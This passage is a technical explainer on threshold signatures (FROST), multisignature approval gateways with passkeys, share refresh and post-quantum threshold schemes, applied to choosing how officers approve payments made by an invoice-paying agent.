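1. The holders generate the key. In distributed key generation, every holder chooses a random polynomial, gives each other holder one point on it, and adds up the points received. The polynomials 2 + *x*, 7 + 9*x* and 7 + 4*x* add up to 5 + 3*x* modulo 11, although nobody has chosen or seen that sum. The holders also need a way to check that everyone's points are consistent. RFC 9591 leaves this step to other specifications and describes only the simpler method with a trusted dealer, who knows the whole key at the start.
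2. Each holder taking part picks two secret nonces, *u* and *v*, and sends the coordinator the commitments *g*^*u* and *g*^*v*. These nonces must stay secret, unlike the nonce in an approval.
3. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the list of all commitments. Each computes the binding factors, one per participant, by hashing the group's public key, the message, the list and that participant's number. The binding factor *b* ties a participant's nonces to this message and these signers, which prevents forgeries that were possible in earlier schemes.
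4. Everyone combines the commitments into the same *R* and computes *q*. Each participant then returns a partial signature, *z* = *u* + *v* · *b* + *w* · *a* · *q*, where *w* is the participant's weight and *a* is now the participant's key share.
5. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures.
6. The verifier checks the result with the ordinary Schnorr equation and the group's public key.

The shares above show that the sum is correct. The nonces, the binding factors and *q* = 4 are arbitrary in this example, but in practice the hash function determines *b* and *q*.

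| | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key share and weight | 8 and 7 | 3 and 5 |
| Nonces *u* and *v* | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| Binding factor *b* | 5 | 2 |
| Partial signature | 2 + 3·5 + 7·8·4 = 241 = 10 | 1 + 4·2 + 5·3·4 = 69 = 3 |

The sum is 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The check uses *g* = 2 and calculates powers modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps. The public key is 2^5 = 9, the combined commitment *R* is 16, and the verifier finds that 2^2 and 16 · 9^4 both equal 4. The signature is valid for the key 5, which neither holder ever computed.

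The run fails if a holder sends a wrong partial signature or stops responding. The coordinator can identify a wrong signature by checking it against that holder's public share, and can start again with other holders. FROST does not solve the display problem either, because the coordinator chooses the message. Each officer's device therefore has to show the payment and refuse to continue until the officer agrees.

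### What a reused nonce reveals

Connolly and colleagues require every holder to delete the nonces after one use. With an ordinary Schnorr key, two different messages signed with the same nonce give two equations with two unknowns, and anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key. A FROST holder has two nonces and a key share, so it takes three equations. Suppose holder 1 uses the nonces from the table in three runs with holder 3, with different messages. If *y* stands for the weight times the share, the three partial signatures give

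```
u + 5v + 4y = 10
u +  v + 7y =  1
u + 3v + 9y =  9      (all modulo 11)
```

The only solution is *u* = 2, *v* = 3 and *y* = 1, and dividing *y* by the weight 7 gives the share, which is 8. The coordinator sees all three partial signatures, and others may see them too, since FROST doesn't require confidential messages. The thief then needs only one more share to sign in a two-of-three group.

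Some single-signer schemes avoid bad random numbers by computing the nonce from the key and the message. In a group, this method can reveal the whole key, because a holder may have to sign the same message again after another participant changes its commitments. RFC 9591 therefore mixes 32 fresh random bytes with the key share for every nonce. Nonces should also never be included in backups, because a device has to store them between the two rounds, and restoring an old copy could bring back used ones.

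### Three designs and three properties

The company can count ordinary signatures, use a threshold signature, or keep one complete key in an HSM that signs only after a quorum has approved. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, compares such designs by three properties:

- The recipient can verify the result as one normal signature, without changing its software.
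- No single participant or component can ever sign alone, including during setup.
- The company can change the signature scheme without replacing the quorum protocol and its secret shares.

| Design | Unchanged verifier | No single component can sign | Replaceable scheme | What a new scheme replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multisignature | No | Yes | Yes | Each officer's key and the code that checks it |
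| Threshold signature | Yes | Yes, with distributed key generation and protection against cheating participants | No | The protocol and all key shares |
| HSM that signs after a quorum | Yes | No | Yes | The key and signing code in the HSM |

None of the six families Porechna surveyed has all three properties. The other three families are general secure computation of a signature, distributed hash-based signatures, and a "dual gate" that combines ordinary signatures with secret shares. Porechna describes the result as a tension between the properties, not a proof that no design can have them all. Producing one normal signature requires either a component that holds the complete key or a distributed protocol designed for that signature scheme.

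The definitions affect the result. General secure computation can keep the same software and load a different signing program, which an operator might reasonably call replaceable. Porechna doesn't count it as replaceable because the key shares change too. The classification also assumes that every component follows its rules, and it leaves out administrative overrides, which matter a great deal in practice. For example, a wallet that counts signatures gives no protection if an add-on module can move money without them.

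When an invoice gateway counts officers' signatures, the bank sees only the service credential, which the gateway can use on its own. For the bank, this is equivalent to using an HSM rather than a multisignature. Porechna makes the same point about digital-asset custody systems in which a rule engine counts approvals and then signs with a master key. Anyone who compromises the rule engine and master key can bypass the quorum.

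### Passkeys and the counting gateway

Ordinary passkey devices cannot take part in FROST. A website can ask a passkey to create a key pair or sign a challenge, and the device answers a signing request with a complete signature. WebAuthn has no function for importing a key share, committing to nonces or returning a partial signature. Ordinary HSMs cannot take part either because, as Porechna notes, their standard firmware does not compute the partial signatures of threshold schemes.

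An app on the officer's phone could run FROST instead and keep its share encrypted, with the passkey's PRF extension supplying the decryption key. But the share would be in the phone's ordinary memory while the app used it, so malware could copy it, which the company bought the hardware to prevent.

The practical solution is a gateway that counts passkey signatures. Every officer gets a separate challenge with a fresh nonce, but all the challenges commit to the same digest *d* and the same approval identifier. The gateway handles each signature that arrives in one database transaction:

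```
BEGIN
  lock approval 'A-5521'; stop unless it is pending and unexpired
  save the signature of 'officer-3', at most one per officer
  n = number of different officers with a valid signature
      from a key that is still active
  if n >= 2: status = 'approved'
COMMIT
```

The gateway has to count officers rather than keys, because an officer with a backup key could otherwise approve a payment alone. It should hold a lock while it saves and counts signatures. Without the lock, two workers could save two signatures at the same moment, each count only one, and leave the approval pending. When the gateway consumes the approval, it should check again that enough of the keys are still active. It should also store the required number in the request, so that nobody can lower it after the officers have started signing.

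Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a similar count for deciding whether a halted agent may resume. All signers sign the same canonical content, the verifier rejects a second signature from the same person, and any change to the list of signers needs its own signed approval. All seven scenarios, with 1,000 events each, ended as expected. In 2,000 of those events, an attacker with one key either forged another person's signature or submitted the same signer twice, and the verifier rejected all of them. The large number of events adds little evidence, because these checks give the same result every time, but a builder should still run each scenario against the gateway.

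Joint approval can also work as a chain. In *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a protocol for recording who authorised an agent, one person issues a signed token and a second person issues another that includes the first token's identifier. A verifier checks both signatures, the link and the shared session. This needs no threshold cryptography, but the second signature covers the first token's identifier and not its content. HDP tokens also describe a permitted scope, including a free-text statement of intent, which the application has to enforce. For an invoice, having both officers sign the same digest is safer.

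Requiring several approver keys doesn't protect against someone who controls the gateway, because the gateway can skip counting the signatures. The gateway remains a single point of failure unless the target system verifies the quorum itself. The bank, for example, would have to know the officers' public keys and refuse any payment without two valid signatures.

If the bank accepts payment orders signed with a company key, an HSM offers a partial solution. The gateway sends the stored request and the officers' signatures to the HSM, which counts the signatures and signs the order if there are enough. Someone who takes over the gateway still cannot pay alone unless they can also change the HSM's program or its list of officers. The HSM must run custom code because it has to parse the order itself and compare it with *d*. The complete key is still in one device, but that device does much less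 than the gateway and is easier to secure.

### Who approved the payment

A multisignature shows which officers approved the payment, because each signature matches one officer's public key. The company can use this to settle disputes and to find out who keeps missing forged invoices.

A threshold signature normally doesn't show who took part. A signature from holders 1 and 3 verifies under the same public key as one from holders 1 and 2, and both look like the work of a single signer. Porechna cites wallets from the custody firm BitGo, whose jointly signed transactions look like ordinary single-key transactions on the blockchain. This protects the signers' privacy from outsiders, but a finance department usually wants a record of who signed.

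The FROST coordinator knows who took part and can record it, but the record is only as reliable as the coordinator. For dependable attribution, each officer also has to sign the request with an ordinary key. The company then needs ordinary keys as well as shares, which removes much of the reason for using a threshold signature.

Porechna's dual gate uses this combination. Each approver signs with an ordinary key and uses secret shares to compute part of the operation's "seal". The shared secrets are two numbers, *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the seal is *k*₁*x* + *k*₂, where *x* is a hash that depends on the operation. Two seals made with the same pair would reveal both numbers, so each pair works only once. The members prepare the pairs in batches, and with 20 members and 10,000 pairs, each member sends about 12 megabytes.

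A thief who steals enough signing keys but no shares cannot produce the seal unless members have already revealed their shares. Approving an operation reveals the member's shares of the pair used for it. The thief could reuse those shares for another operation if enough members with stolen keys had approved the first one and the verifier had not yet marked the pair as used.

The benefit also depends on where the officers keep their shares. If an officer's phone holds both the signing key and the shares, malware that controls the phone can use both. How to replace the shares without interrupting approvals is still an open question, and the published code is only a demonstrator from EternaX Labs, Porechna's employer. An invoice gateway would gain little from the dual gate because the gateway would still hold the bank credential.

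### Refreshing shares and removing a member

A thief could steal one share this year and another next year. Share refresh prevents the thief from combining them. The holders add a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, which changes every share but not the secret. Adding 4*x* to the earlier example gives 5 + 7*x*, with these results:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 0 | 3 |
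| New share | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The new shares of holders 1 and 3 still give 7 · 1 + 5 · 4 = 27 = 5. If the thief combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one, the result is 7 · 8 + 5 · 4 = 76 = 10 instead of 5. The public key stays the same, so the refresh doesn't affect the verifier. In practice, every holder contributes a random polynomial, so nobody knows the total change.

Refresh works only if the holders delete their old shares and the thief has not already collected enough of them. It also doesn't stop malware still on a holder's device from copying the new share.

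Multisignatures have no equivalent of share refresh, but at the invoice gateway, replacing a leaked key takes only a new enrolment and a changed database entry. Share refresh is more useful when changing the public key is slow or expensive, for example if a bank needs weeks to register a new one.

Removing an officer from a multisignature is just as simple and works like revoking a lost key. Until a replacement enrolls, approval requires both remaining officers instead of any two of three, and the chance of reaching enough officers falls from 0.972 to 0.81. The gateway should not lower the required number automatically, because a thief could then weaken the quorum by getting keys revoked.

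To remove holder 3 from a threshold signature scheme, the remaining holders have to refresh their shares without holder 3 and delete the old ones. Deleting holder 3's name from a list is not enough, because the old share still works with any other old share. If one of the remaining holders secretly keeps an old share, that person and holder 3 can still sign. When the company cannot rely on deletion, it needs a new key. Raising the quorum from two to three also requires new shares, because the polynomial needs a higher degree.

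### Threshold signatures after quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from the public keys of common signature schemes, including Schnorr signatures and the elliptic-curve signatures most passkeys use. In 2024 NIST published two replacements: ML-DSA, which uses mathematical lattices, and SLH-DSA, which uses only hash functions. Both standards describe a single signer.

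SLH-DSA is harder to adapt for several signers than Schnorr signatures were. It derives its secret values by hashing a secret seed. Hashing does not preserve sums, so signers who hold shares of the seed cannot hash them to get shares of those values. Porechna cites a 2026 result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas showing that, without a trusted dealer or prior preparation, the signers must compute the hash function jointly if a majority of them may be malicious. This is possible but extremely slow, and Porechna knows of no complete threshold version of SLH-DSA that works without a dealer.

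ML-DSA is more promising because much of its calculation consists of sums and products. But its secret values must be small, and ordinary Shamir shares of a small number are large. Signers also have to discard and repeat attempts whose result could reveal something about the key. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* announces a talk on Mithril, a threshold version of ML-DSA with "short shares", according to the talk's title.

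Mithril is an entry in a public call that NIST (2026) released on 20 January. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for schemes whose output works with the normal verifier, along with open-source code and measurements. Submitters must prove security against actively cheating participants and discuss how the holders could recover from thefts over time, for example by refreshing shares. The call collects reference material and may lead to recommendations, but it does not select a standard.

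Teams must first present a preview of their scheme. NIST lists 26 previews from the first round, 10 from the second and 24 from the third. It scheduled the third-round talks for 30 September to 13 October 2026. The previews include FROST and three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS). Patents may apply to Mithril and TALUS, according to their previews. NIST will set the deadlines for full submissions only after the third round, so a company should not plan on having a finished, well-reviewed threshold ML-DSA product soon.

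The change is much easier for a gateway that counts signatures. Each officer can register a new key when suitable devices become available, and old and new schemes can work side by side. During the transition, a quantum attacker could forge the signatures of officers who still have old keys. In a two-of-three group with one old key, the attacker would then need a signature from only one of the other two officers. Once such an attack becomes realistic, the gateway should require at least two signatures from new keys. Because approvals expire after 15 minutes, the company can wait for good devices, though old records would lose value as evidence if someone could later forge the signatures in them.

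### Choosing for the invoice agent

Requiring two signatures on every invoice would double the officers' work and make them more likely to approve without reading. The company should therefore require a second one only where one stolen key or one mistake would be expensive.

| Decision | Signatures required |
|---|---|
| Pay up to 200 euros to an account the company has paid before | None, within the daily cap |
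| Pay more than 200 euros to such an account | One officer, up to the daily limit for single approvals |
| Exceed that limit, pay a new account or change a supplier's account number | Two of three officers |
| Add an approver key, raise a limit or change the policy | Two of three officers, with a day's delay and a notice to all three |
| Suspend a key | One officer, immediately |

The limit for single approvals, like the daily cap, has to apply to the day's total. If payments with fewer than two signatures are limited to a total of 10,000 euros a day, a thief with the agent key and one approver key can take 40,000 euros over the weekend, compared with 200,000 under the earlier limit of 50,000 a day. The thief could also suspend the other officers' keys, but this only stops payments, since enrolling a replacement still needs two signatures.

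The three officers should use passkeys that cannot leave their devices, with at least two different device models among them, and the gateway should count their signatures. This requires no new cryptography, shows who approved each payment and lets the company replace one key at a time. FROST is worth considering if the bank accepts only one signature from one registered key and the company wants no device to hold that key. The officers would then need special software on their phones and would have to make a separate ordinary signature for the approval record.

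Before building any of this, the company should ask whether the bank can require two registered users to release large payments. If the officers confirm those payments directly with the bank, from devices and logins the gateway cannot use, even someone who controls the gateway cannot complete the payments.
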